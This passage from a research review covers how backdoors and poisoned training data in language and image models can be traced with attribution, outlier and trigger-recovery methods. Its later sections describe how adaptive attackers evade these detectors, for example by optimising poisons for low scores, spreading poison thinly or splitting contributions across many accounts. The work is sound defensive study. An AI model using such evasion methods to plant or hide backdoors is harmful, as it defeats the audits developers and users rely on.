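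In the test with wrong answers, representation similarity alone had an AUPRC of 0.100, the same as chance. Adding both missing factors raised it to 0.984, but neither factor was enough by itself. Representation gradient tracing also combines activations with information about the answer, so it might work better than similarity alone on harmless triggers, but the conditional backdoor test didn't include it.

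### From fine-tuning sets to a pretraining corpus

Poisons made up 5% of the data in the insult test and 10% in the science-question test. Both are far larger shares than the 250 documents made up in Souly and colleagues' pretraining corpus.

In the science test, TracIn with the answer logit ranked about 78 of the 4,000 clean examples, or 1.9%, among its top 500. Suppose it had the same error rates on a 10-trillion-token corpus of 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. To catch 84% of the poisons, a developer would also have to flag about 190 million clean documents, which is too many to read. The developer might be willing to delete 1.9% of the corpus unread, but about 40 poisons would remain.

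The scores would also need some changes. Representation gradient tracing uses positions at the end of the prompt and the start of the response. Web pages have no prompt or response, so the defender would have to choose other positions, and the wrong choice could miss a trigger in the middle of a document.

Computing the gradient for one document requires a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as training on it once. Scoring a whole corpus at one checkpoint therefore takes roughly as much computation as pretraining the model, and TracIn repeats this at every checkpoint. Representation similarity needs only the forward pass, which is about a third of the computation.

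Li and colleagues timed attribution on a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, using a single H100 graphics processor, with all the parameters of Llama-2-7B in training. Representation gradient tracing took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours. At the same time per example, 10 billion documents would take a cluster of 1,000 H100s about 36 days with representation gradient tracing and 32 years with LESS. Both estimates are probably too low, since web documents tend to be longer than the instructions in the test.

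The methods differ even more in storage. A defender who wants to investigate several bad outputs would rather save the results than process the corpus again for each one. A full gradient takes up 25.1 gigabytes per example, or 251 exabytes for 10 billion documents. A compressed LESS gradient takes up 32 kilobytes per example, or 320 terabytes for the same corpus, and a representation gradient signature takes up 14 kilobytes, or 140 terabytes. Li and colleagues consider applying their method to a corpus of trillions of tokens tractable, but a substantial engineering challenge.

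Some methods need less computation. Jiao and colleagues compared the computation used by several methods for choosing good pretraining data for a model with 1 billion parameters. Gradient similarity took 11 times the computation of training on a random selection, representation similarity took 4.3 times, and MATES, which trains a small language model to predict the influence scores, took 1.13 times. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a probe that traced a harmful behaviour to preference data (records of which of two responses people or models prefer). The probe outperformed gradient-based methods with a tenth of the computation, not counting the computation needed to train it.

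These shortcuts have to learn from examples what influential or harmful data look like. This works for broad qualities such as usefulness, which millions of documents share. A backdoor created by 250 documents is harder, because a random sample of one million documents out of 10 billion would be unlikely to contain any of them.

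## Can poisons be found before any bad output has been seen?

On ordinary inputs, a backdoored model answers much as a clean one would, and tracing those answers leads to ordinary training examples. A defender who has seen no bad output therefore needs either something to trace in its place or a way to recognise poisons without tracing an output. Both approaches depend on assumptions about how poisons differ from clean data.

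### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no detector can do without such assumptions. Their argument has three premises:

1. Robust statistics can separate bad data from clean data only by assuming something about the clean data, for example that they are roughly normally distributed.
2. Nobody has a comparable description of how natural images are distributed.
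3. A trigger is a pattern that makes the model favour a label, and many natural features do the same.

It follows that a detector with nothing but the dataset can't tell a trigger from a natural feature.

Two demonstrations by Khaddaj and colleagues support the third premise. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. In the second, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

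Suppose a clean dataset contains 50 photographs of cats in hats, because some owners dress up their cats. An attacker could have planted the same 50 photographs. The two datasets would be identical, so a detector must flag the photographs in both or in neither.

The third premise is weaker for attacks with wrong labels. Anyone who knows what a stop sign looks like can see that Gu and colleagues' doctored stop signs are mislabelled as speed-limit signs. But that knowledge is an assumption about clean data, so the example still fits the argument. Detection is still possible, but each method works only as far as its assumption holds. Some defences assume that poisons form a separate cluster in the model's representations. Others assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat.

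### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the success of the attack. They call a feature strong if adding one more example of it to the training data has a large effect on other examples that have it. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training data contain *k* others. The output is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength is then

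*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

Suppose there are *p* poisons and each model trains on a random share α of the data, so it sees about α*p* poisons. The assumption is that, at *k* = α*p*, the trigger's strength is at least δ greater than that of any other feature with *p* examples.

The case for it is that a model trained without poisons does badly on triggered examples and a model trained on all *p* does well, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between, though not necessarily at α*p*. In one test on CIFAR-10, 5% of the training images were poisons, and random halves of the data contained so many that adding or removing one made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, which is another case of masking. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% largely restored the measured strength.

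The detection algorithm works as follows:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data. The tests used 100,000 small networks for each set-up.
2. For each training example, fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output on it from which examples were in the subset. The weights estimate how much each example supports this one.
3. Look for a group whose members support one another much more than outsiders support them. Start from a random group and keep making the swap between a member and a non-member that helps most, until no swap helps.
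4. Repeat the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, and score each example by how often it ends up in the final group.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

Attribution can use each training example as a query against all the others. This doesn't require an observed bad output, because a poisoned example contains the trigger and the attacker's label and is therefore already an instance of the bad behaviour.

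If the linear formulas have a mean squared error of at most ε, and δ is greater than 2*pC*ε^(1/2)*n*^(1/4) for some constant *C*, the group of size *p* with the greatest mutual support is guaranteed to be exactly the set of poisons. This condition is demanding, since with 750 poisons among 50,000 images, δ must be more than about 22,000 times *C*√ε. The guarantee also requires knowing *p* and finding the best group. Finding that group is computationally intractable in general, and the guarantee doesn't cover the swapping search.

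The search still worked well in practice. The table shows how often a random poison outscored a random clean image, followed by the retrained model's accuracy on images with the trigger. Low accuracy means the attack still works. SPECTRE is an older method, described below.

| Poisons' labels | Share of data | Poison outscores clean image | No defence | SPECTRE | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
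| Wrong | 1.5% | 94% | 20% | 20% | 85% |
| Wrong | 5% | 92% | 13% | not reported | 83% |
| Wrong, second version | 1.5% | 74% | 50% | 45% | 84% |
| Wrong, second version | 5% | 80% | 11% | not reported | 84% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 93% | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| Correct | 5% | 93% | 42% | 51% | 85% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 5% | 91% | 72% | 77% | 84% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 10% | 96% | 52% | 52% | 85% |

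These results required deleting 10% of the training set, or 20% in one case. When 1.5% of the images are poisons, at least 85% of the deleted images are clean. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, based on the assumption that poisons don't help the model on clean images, did slightly better in six of the eight set-ups, though it left the last attack partly working.

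### Triggers that occur naturally

Standard defences did badly against everyday objects used as triggers in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022). The team searched ImageNet and another public collection, Open Images, for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. To make jeans a trigger, they took unedited photographs that happened to show jeans with a guitar or a motorcycle, and gave them all the attacker's label.

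With 20% of the training data poisoned in this way, models trained on Open Images gave the attacker's label to 68% of new images with the trigger object. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate cluster of poisons within each class, found 10% of the poisons. STRIP, which checks how stable the model's answers are when the input is altered, found 4%. Spectral signatures, an outlier test on representations, found 65%, but deleting the flagged examples and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

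Khaddaj and colleagues' method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature. None of these defences does, so the results don't directly test the method, but they do give a reason to doubt its assumption. Jeans look different from one photograph to the next, and a trigger that works only 68% of the time, even with a fifth of the data poisoned, may be weaker than many features of the clean images.

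Khaddaj and colleagues respond that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one first. This argument justifies the definition, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to find the attacker's images. On a clean dataset, the method might rank photographs of tennis balls highest.

### Using each example as its own query

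Self-influence is a substitute for the missing query that takes much less compute. It is the effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. When influence is measured with gradient dot products at a single checkpoint, self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient. It is high for an example that the model could fit only by training on it, such as an isolated photograph with the wrong label.

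Self-influence may not single out poisons that support one another, because they are not isolated. For the line through the origin, a point's self-influence is (*xr*)²/Σ*x*². With ten clean points at *x* = 1 and two poisons at *x* = 10, each poison scores 25 times as high as a clean point. With ten poisons, all twenty points have the same score. With twenty poisons, each clean point scores four times as high as a poison, because the line passes close to the poisons and misses the clean points.

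In Hammoudeh and Lowd's speech backdoor attack, many clean recordings had longer gradients than any of the poisons, and gradient length also identified poisons poorly in their image attack. Rescaling the gradients, as GAS does, wouldn't help, because the cosine similarity between a gradient and itself is always 1 and every example would get the same self-influence score.

### Outliers in the representations

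SPECTRE (2021) needs no query because it looks for examples whose internal representations in the model are unusual. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), it estimates the mean and covariance of each class's representations with robust methods, so that the poisons distort the estimates less. It then rescales the representations so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, and removes the examples that stand out most.

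The rescaling matters because a trigger may shift the representation in a direction where clean examples hardly differ. If clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 3 is only 0.3 standard deviations in the first, too small to stand out, but six standard deviations in the second.

The method assumes that poisons stand out, but often they don't. In Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate from 91% to 12% for one backdoor whose poisoned images were correctly labeled. The rate stayed at 90% for another backdoor, whose attacker had picked the images where the trigger would work best. The method also did little in most of Khaddaj and colleagues' tests. Each group was proposing a rival method, but their results agree.

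### Searching for the attack's target

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, FIT, searches the test inputs a defender cares about for any whose predictions depend on an unusual number of highly influential training examples. A targeted prediction has a cluster of these strong influences, whereas an ordinary one tends to draw on many weak ones.

For each test input, FIT uses the model's own answer as the label and computes the GAS score of every training example. It then measures how far each score lies above the median, in units of a robust measure of spread, so that the poisons can't inflate the cutoff.

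The measure of spread is the Q estimator of Rousseeuw and Croux. It sorts the distances between all pairs of values, picks the one about a quarter of the way up the list, and multiplies it by 2.2219 to match the standard deviation on normal data. For the numbers 1 to 8 and 900, there are 36 distances. The tenth smallest is 2, so Q is 4.4, and the 900 lies about 200 Qs above the median. Like the MAD, Q has a breakdown point of 50%, but it doesn't assume that the data are symmetric, which suits scores with outliers on one side only. On normal data, the MAD also needs about twice as many values as Q to be equally precise.

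FIT ranks test inputs by their κ-th highest score rather than their highest, so that one odd training example is not enough to flag an input. As a result, it tends to miss attacks with fewer than κ poisons. It also works poorly when poisons make up around 10% of the data, because they are then too common to be outliers.

On the speech, image and text attacks described earlier, FIT ranked the targets almost perfectly for both backdoors and the text poison. For the clean-label image poison, it ranked the one targeted photograph first about three times in four.

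These results are strong, but the test inputs always included a target, which for a backdoor means an input with the trigger. A developer who checks a model before release is unlikely to have one. FIT is better suited to a deployed model, where an attacker may already have used the trigger without anyone noticing the bad output.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

If no triggered input is available, the defender can try to extract the trigger from the trained model. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner in February 2026 that relies on backdoored language models memorising their poisons. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, then generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings. Many of the continuations are close copies of poisons, including the trigger.

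The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer, and the model's attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the trigger tend to be low. The scanner tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts to see whether the answers change.

It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. Setting off a backdoor often doesn't require the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time.

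The scanner can find candidates without information about the attacker's goal, but its final test depends on the kind of behaviour. One version checks whether the answers become alike, and the other runs a security scan on generated code. A backdoor that subtly slanted the model's opinions might pass both tests.

A recovered trigger can supply the query that attribution needs, but if the training data are available, a text search for the trigger may be enough. Attribution would help mainly when some of the poisons don't contain the trigger.

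*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models for testing how well defenders can recover triggers. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Searching for a trigger by following the model's gradients failed, but trying tokens one by one and ranking them by attack success rate found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

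That search is feasible only for very short triggers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that many tokens other than the planted one also made the models comply with harmful requests. In one model, the real trigger ranked only in the middle. Poisoning had made these models easy to manipulate in general, which is a useful warning sign. But a harmful answer obtained with another token may not depend on the trigger, and would then be a poor query for finding the poisons.

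The post also argues that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something that works like a backdoor, and every language model has countless others. This is Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applied to models instead of datasets. A backdoor is bad because of what it does, so the defender needs some idea of what counts as bad.

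### Narrowing the audit to one task

Some attacks have no trigger phrase to recover. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models that insert the attacker's content, such as a place name, whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing a short verse. They planted 10, 30 or 50 poisons among 1,000 clean examples. Their method, published in October 2026, compares the fine-tuned model with the base model from which it was made:

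1. Give both models prompts from 141 candidate tasks and measure how much their probabilities for the next token differ. Keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. Sample answers from both models on those three tasks. Raise an alarm if some new string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the base model's.

The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. It identified the right task for 45 of the 53 models that put the attacker's content in at least 60% of their answers. It raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models.

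Narrowing the search keeps false alarms rare. When Sun and colleagues tested all 141 tasks instead of three, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also introduces recurring words. The poisoned task must also be among those tested. When it was left out, the method missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models.

Sun and colleagues also ran Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on 18 of their own poisoned models, which had no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the attacker's content. It flagged two of four models that did have a trigger phrase. This is a lower rate than in the scanner's original tests, but four models are too few to conclude much.

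### What a few verified poisons are worth

A defender who has seen no bad output may still have come across some poisons. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from two verified poisons and 20 verified clean images, two from each class of CIFAR-10. It uses a separate network, trained on other images, to measure the similarity between each remaining training image *i* and each verified image *j*. The image's score is a weighted vote:

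score(*i*) = Σⱼ *g*ⱼ exp(τ sim(*i*, *j*)) / Σⱼ exp(τ sim(*i*, *j*)),

where *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. If τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all the clean images, it scores 0.67 and SAGE removes it. With a similarity of 0.7 to the poisons, it scores 0.42 and stays.

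SAGE was tested against three clean-label attacks without triggers, each with 500 poisons among 50,000 images. It found an average of 480 to 500 poisons per attack, a recall of at least 96%. Of the 769 to 995 images it removed per attack, 35% to 51% were clean, which amounts to at most about 1% of the clean data. One of the attacks was Witches' Brew. Δ-Influence had found only 8% of that attack's poisons when it started from a known poison, though the two tests used different set-ups.

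The choice of verified clean images also affected how many clean images SAGE wrongly removed. In a separate comparison, it removed about 200 when Han and colleagues chose the verified images equally from all classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose them at random. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, recall fell to 50% (126 of 250 poisons), and SAGE wrongly removed 61 clean images.

SAGE doesn't use the trained model, so it measures how similar examples are rather than how they influence the model. Its success suggests that a suitable network can detect similarities among these poisons, even though people can barely see the changes.

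Finding the two poisons is the hard part. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. If 1% of the images are poisons and an inspector recognises 14% of those, finding two takes about 1,400 inspections on average. In a corpus of 10 billion documents with 250 poisons, even an inspector who missed none would have to read about 80 million documents to find two.

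## Can an attacker who knows the method avoid detection?

Most of the attacks that detectors have caught weren't designed to evade them. Good results against such attacks are weak evidence that a detector will still work once developers adopt it, because attackers will then have a reason to study it. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a pattern so far in which a defence treats some feature of the poisons as a warning sign, and a later attack suppresses that feature while preserving the attack's effect on the model. Showing that a detector is reliable therefore requires testing it against an attacker who adapts to it.

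### What a fair test gives the attacker

Researchers usually publish their detectors, so a fair test assumes that the attacker has the formula, the code and the settings. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which studies backdoors made only by changing labels, gave its simulated attacker the defender's scoring code so that both sides used exactly the same version. Hammoudeh and Lowd also gave their attacker the clean training data and any pretrained parameters. They normally withheld the random seed, which a real attacker can't know.

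Testing a detector against a simulated attacker can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that the detector is strong, because a better attack may exist that nobody tried. Researchers testing their own detector also have less reason to keep looking for one than a real attacker does. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* therefore calls its result a lower bound on what an attacker who knows the method might achieve, and doesn't claim that the method withstands adaptive attacks.

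### Two attacks on gradient similarity

Hammoudeh and Lowd ran two adaptive tests of GAS, their score based on gradient directions. In one, the attacker planted image backdoors that make a model mistake cars for dogs. The triggers were fixed, so the attacker could only choose which photographs to add them to, and chose ones likely to get low scores. The AUPRC of GAS fell from 0.997 to between 0.925 and 0.940, depending on how the attacker estimated the scores. A real attacker would probably lower it less, because this one knew the model's random starting parameters.

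The other test used the clean-label image poison, which had been the hardest attack to detect with GAS. This attack already optimises the poisoned images, so the researchers made it optimise for low GAS scores as well. They also tested FIT, which uses GAS scores to find the attacker's target image.

| | Ordinary attack | Also optimised for low scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC for the poisons | 0.73 | 0.68 |
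| AUPRC for the target | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Attack success rate | 64.3% | 63.1% |

With a single target, the AUPRC is one divided by the target's rank, so an average of 0.78 means FIT still usually ranked the target first or second.

The effect varied between pairs of classes. For birds that the attacker wanted classified as dogs, the AUPRC for the poisons fell from 0.77 to 0.65, while for frogs classified as deer it rose from 0.83 to 0.86. GAS-L, which rescales each layer separately, was more vulnerable when used to find the target. Its average AUPRC fell from 0.51 to 0.37, even though the attacker had optimised against GAS, not GAS-L.

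The evasive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary attack in the main experiments, mostly because the researchers used fewer models when making the poisons. They had to do this because optimising against GAS took at least 12 times as much memory. Using fewer models alone lowered the success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%, and evasion lowered it by only another 1.2 percentage points.

Giving evasion more weight lowered the attack's success rate to 50.0% at one stronger setting and to 4.8% at the strongest. An attacker who needs only one misclassification might accept a 50% success rate, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report detection results only for the mildest setting, so we don't know how well that attack would evade detection.

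The defender's clean-up also removed a smaller share of the poisons. It deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model, repeating until the model stops giving the attacker's answer. Across the four pairs of classes, it removed between 18% and 85% of the evasive poisons, compared with 36% to 89% of the ordinary ones in the main experiments. Evasion may not be the only reason, since the two sets of experiments also used different numbers of poisons and different models to make them.

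### How strong was the test?

These results show that GAS doesn't fail at the first attempt to evade it, but they are much weaker evidence that it would withstand a serious one. The researchers used optimisation to adapt only one attack, against a small image network. They chose it partly because their other optimised attack, on text, can only swap whole words, which gives the attacker less freedom. That leaves no adaptive test of GAS on a language model.

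The simulated attacker also optimised against an approximation of the GAS score. The true score depends on the whole training run, which depends on the poisons, so nobody can optimise against it exactly. The approximation used four checkpoints because the GPUs had only 11.5 gigabytes of memory. Current GPUs have several times as much, so an attacker using them could estimate the score more closely.

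### Where the method should fail

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their search for targets to fail if the data contains very few poisons, if poisons make up around 10% of it, or if the poisons seem no more influential than clean examples.

How few poisons an attacker can use depends on the attack. The text attack didn't work consistently with fewer than 10 poisons, so the attacker couldn't hide by planting only a few. But Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poisoned image when the developer retrained just the last layer. FIT would probably miss such an attack, although GAS could still rank the poison first if the defender already had the bad prediction.

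Hammoudeh and Lowd consider an attacker who controls 10% of the training data very powerful and hard to stop in any case. That is fair for a web corpus but less so for fine-tuning, where one contributor might supply that share of a small dataset. In Wan and colleagues' largest attack, poisoned examples made up 8% of the data.

They say it is an empirical question whether an attacker can make poisons seem no more influential than clean examples. They try to do this in two adaptive tests.

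### Adaptive tests of other detectors

Poison detectors that don't use attribution have done well or badly depending on how much the attacker knew. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to give poisons a high loss and a small set of trusted clean images a low one. They tested it against more adaptive attacks than Hammoudeh and Lowd did. An attacker with full knowledge had the datasets, the procedure and the architecture of every network in the detector, while one with partial knowledge lacked only the architectures.

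The table gives results for seven image backdoors. The last three use correct labels. The two columns on attack success are for an attacker with full knowledge.

| Backdoor | Recall, partial knowledge | Recall, full knowledge | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after deleting flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.7% | 60.6% | 93.1% | 58.3% |
| Blended | 99.6% | 98.1% | 83.7% | 8.4% |
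| WaNet | 83.4% | 65.3% | 41.2% | 11.4% |
| ISSBA | 90.6% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 22.5% |
| Label-Consistent | 98.6% | 41.4% | 95.6% | 20.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.4% | 85.4% | 34.2% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 36.0% | 25.3% | 5.5% |

The detector's recall was at least 83% when the attacker didn't know the architectures, but fell as low as 36% when the attacker knew them. High recall could also come with many false positives. Against Sleeper Agent, when the attacker had partial knowledge, the detector wrongly flagged 47% of the clean images.

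Pan and colleagues found that evasion weakened some triggers even on an undefended model, but the evasive versions of BadNets and Label-Consistent still worked more than 93% of the time. Deleting the flagged images still left BadNets with a success rate above 50%. The researchers then trained the model to unlearn the flagged images, which cut every attack's success rate to about 3% or less but in one case also reduced accuracy on clean images to 71%.

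They suggest keeping the detector's architecture secret. This helps only until the secret leaks or the attacker guesses a similar architecture.

Han and colleagues also rely partly on secrecy for SAGE, which compares training images with a few verified poisons. They point out that an attacker may not have the weights of the network that makes the comparison, and can't know which images the defender will verify later. The second secret is harder to discover because the defender verifies those images only after the attack. Neither secret helps if the poisons don't resemble one another, as SAGE assumes they do. Han and colleagues expect that making the poisons more varied would make each one less effective, but they leave testing this to future work.

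### Turning the scores against the defender

Attackers may also want to manipulate a defence rather than evade it. Hammoudeh and Lowd found a way to misuse their own clean-up procedure, which deletes training data until a suspicious prediction changes. If the prediction was correct, the procedure deletes data until the model gets it wrong.

This can happen when a trigger appears on an image that actually belongs to the attacker's class. FIT wrongly identified such images as targets in 5% to 20% of cases, depending on the trigger. The clean-up then removed 28% to 51% of the clean training data, and the model's accuracy fell by 6 to 21 percentage points. The defender can prevent this by having a person check the image's true label first, or by capping how much data the procedure may delete without review.

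People who supply data can also influence attribution scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant in shared training can inflate its own score, and shift other participants' scores, without making the model less accurate. Those scores measured how useful each participant's data was, so a developer who used them to decide whom to trust could favour an attacker.

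### Poison spread over many ordinary-looking examples

Attacks in which no single example matters much pose a different threat. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that survived eleven data-level defences, including one that paraphrased every sample. None of these defences was an attribution method, so it is unclear how well attribution would work, but there are reasons to expect it to struggle.

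The argument that poisons should score high applies when a few poisons have a large joint effect. If thousands of examples share that effect, each example's effect can be small. Suppose a dataset has a million examples, and the clean examples' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001. The poisons' scores have the same standard deviation but a higher mean. The attack needs a total effect of 1, split equally among the poisons, and we ignore masking.

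| Number of poisons | Average score of a poison | Share of poisons in the top 1% of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.004 | about 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 1.3% |

With 250 poisoned examples, their average score is four standard deviations above that of clean examples, and deleting the highest-scoring 1% of the data removes nearly all of them. With 10,000, the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, and deleting the highest-scoring 1% works hardly better than deleting examples at random. Reading the flagged examples wouldn't help either if each one looks ordinary.

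Attribution might still identify the poisons as a group. If all 10,000 came from one supplier, their average score would be 0.0001. For a clean group of that size, chance would typically move the average by only 0.00001, so the supplier would stand out clearly. Scoring by supplier requires reliable records of who supplied what, and an attacker could get around it by contributing through many accounts. It also requires a query that shows the bad behaviour, and a slight bias in a model's opinions may never produce a single output that a defender would recognise as wrong.

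### Does evasion always weaken the attack?

A poison has to help change the model's answer, so if a score measured the poisons' joint effect exactly, poisons with a joint score of zero would do nothing. Hammoudeh and Lowd make a similar point about their adaptive attack, in which the poisons had to remain influential while appearing not to be. The attack's success dropped sharply when they gave evasion more weight, which fits this argument.

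But attackers only have to keep their poisons' scores low, and the scores used in practice can be far from the poisons' real effect. Masking widens this gap. In the earlier example of a line fitted to a few points, the attacker could plant a few more poisons to shrink each one's influence score without weakening the attack.

GAS closes part of this gap because it doesn't penalise poisons for being easy to learn. But an attacker can still exploit weaknesses in FIT, which depends on GAS, without making the attack much less effective. On two of the speech backdoors, cutting the poisoned recordings from 30 to 10 lowered FIT's AUPRC for finding targets from 0.96 to 0.80, while the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time. The evasive version of BadNets also lost little strength.

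Evading detection made some of the attacks tried so far less effective, but nothing guarantees that it will. Most of these tests added evasion to an existing attack. An attack designed from the start to be hard to trace might lose less effectiveness.

Avoiding detection may instead require the attacker to control much of the data. The success of Draganov and colleagues' attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, and in their main experiments every training example was a poison. An attacker who can add only a few hundred documents to a web corpus therefore couldn't use it, but someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could. Ranking the examples would then be useless, because the developer would have to reject the entire dataset.

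## Does removing the flagged examples remove the backdoor?

Even a good ranking doesn't guarantee that deleting the flagged examples and retraining will remove the backdoor. Removing every poisoned example ends the attack, but few methods find them all. Removing most of them can be more than enough or achieve almost nothing, depending on which ones remain and how many the attack needs.

### Deleting until the prediction changes

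Hammoudeh and Lowd decide how much to delete by repeatedly removing the examples with the highest GAS scores and retraining until the model stops giving the attacker's answer. The table shows what filtering with GAS and its layer-by-layer version, GAS-L, removed in the four attacks on speech, images and text described earlier.

| Attack | Poisons removed, GAS | Clean data removed, GAS | Poisons removed, GAS-L | Clean data removed, GAS-L |
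|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 98.1% | 0.17% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 92.3% | 0.73% |
| Text poison | 99.6% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| Image poison | 65.1% | 0.02% | 58.6% | 0.03% |

Average accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. By comparison, "Deep k-NN" reports deleting 4.3% of the clean data to stop the image poison.

The researchers deleted examples until the attack failed on the input they were analysing, so other inputs with the same trigger are better evidence of whether the backdoor was removed. On these, the speech backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS and 6.5% with GAS-L. The image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the attack, since the image models also got about 4% of ordinary images wrong.

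Of the image backdoor's 150 poisons, GAS left about 19 in the data and GAS-L about 12. If the defender checks only one query image, deletion can stop too early, because the model may classify that image correctly while still getting others with the trigger wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest using several bad predictions if the defender has them, and stopping only when the model gets all of them right.

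### Δ-Influence after retraining

Li and colleagues' Δ-Influence method relabels and alters a misclassified image, then flags the training examples whose influence scores drop. Changing the label contributes most to finding poisons, while altering the image reduces false alarms. On CIFAR-10's patch backdoor, changing only the label gave 97.5% recall and 4.0% precision. Altering only the image gave 68.9% recall and 14.4% precision, and doing both gave 99.1% and 17.6%.

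Li and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate after retraining was below 5%. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets. The next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, each succeeded in three. The researchers had tuned the detectors' settings on a validation set to balance recall against false alarms. A defender with one bad image and no known poisons would struggle to tune them this way.

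Filtering by plain influence scores can also remove a backdoor if the defender deletes enough data. On ImageNette, deleting the images flagged by EK-FAC cut the patch backdoor's success rate to 0.3%, but this removed about 3,000 clean images along with some 850 poisons. The retrained model was 68.7% accurate, compared with 79.7% after Δ-Influence.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so the team also tried ways to make a model unlearn the flagged examples with less compute. Continuing to train on the remaining data worked about as well as retraining from scratch. A method based on gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the flagged examples, removed the attacks but also reduced accuracy, because most of those examples were clean.

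Gradient ascent may work better when most of the flagged examples really are poisons. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, applied it to models that summarise documents. Their poisons taught the models to write toxic, biased or false summaries, or negative summaries of positive articles. The researchers ranked training examples by their influence on 1,000 clean documents, then checked the highest-scoring ones for signs of these problems. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisons.

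Unlearning these examples restored 85.3% of the models' original behaviour on average, using a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for retraining. It restored 78% to 82% when attackers tried to evade detection. But these attacks had no trigger, and poisoned examples made up at least 2.5% of the training data. The checks also require the defender to know what kind of harm to look for.

### When recall is misleading

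Recall can be a poor guide to whether deleting the flagged examples ends an attack. When Li and colleagues tested the clean-label attack Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, deleting the examples that Δ-Influence flagged ended the attack, although they included only 19% of the poisons. When the researchers instead kept those poisons and deleted the other 81%, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. These success rates are coarse because the attack has a single target image and the researchers averaged over only three runs.

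This is encouraging for attribution, which should first find the poisons that most affect the bad output. But other attacks spread their effect more evenly across the poisons. Li and colleagues report that the defender must remove nearly all the poisons to stop the backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image. The patch backdoor is easier to remove, although they cite earlier work in which deleting a random half of its poisons was not enough.

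*TraceGuard* shows the opposite problem, where a filter finds most of the poisons but the attack survives. It filters image-text pairs by looking for suspicious relationships across the dataset. It doesn't compute attribution scores, but its retraining tests are relevant to any defence that deletes data. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. After retraining, the measure of attack success was at most 1% for 13 attacks and higher for the other six.

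For some attacks, the researchers also removed every poison and kept all the clean data, to see how well a perfect filter would do. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Attack | Nothing removed | TraceGuard | Every poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 34.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| BadCLIP | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
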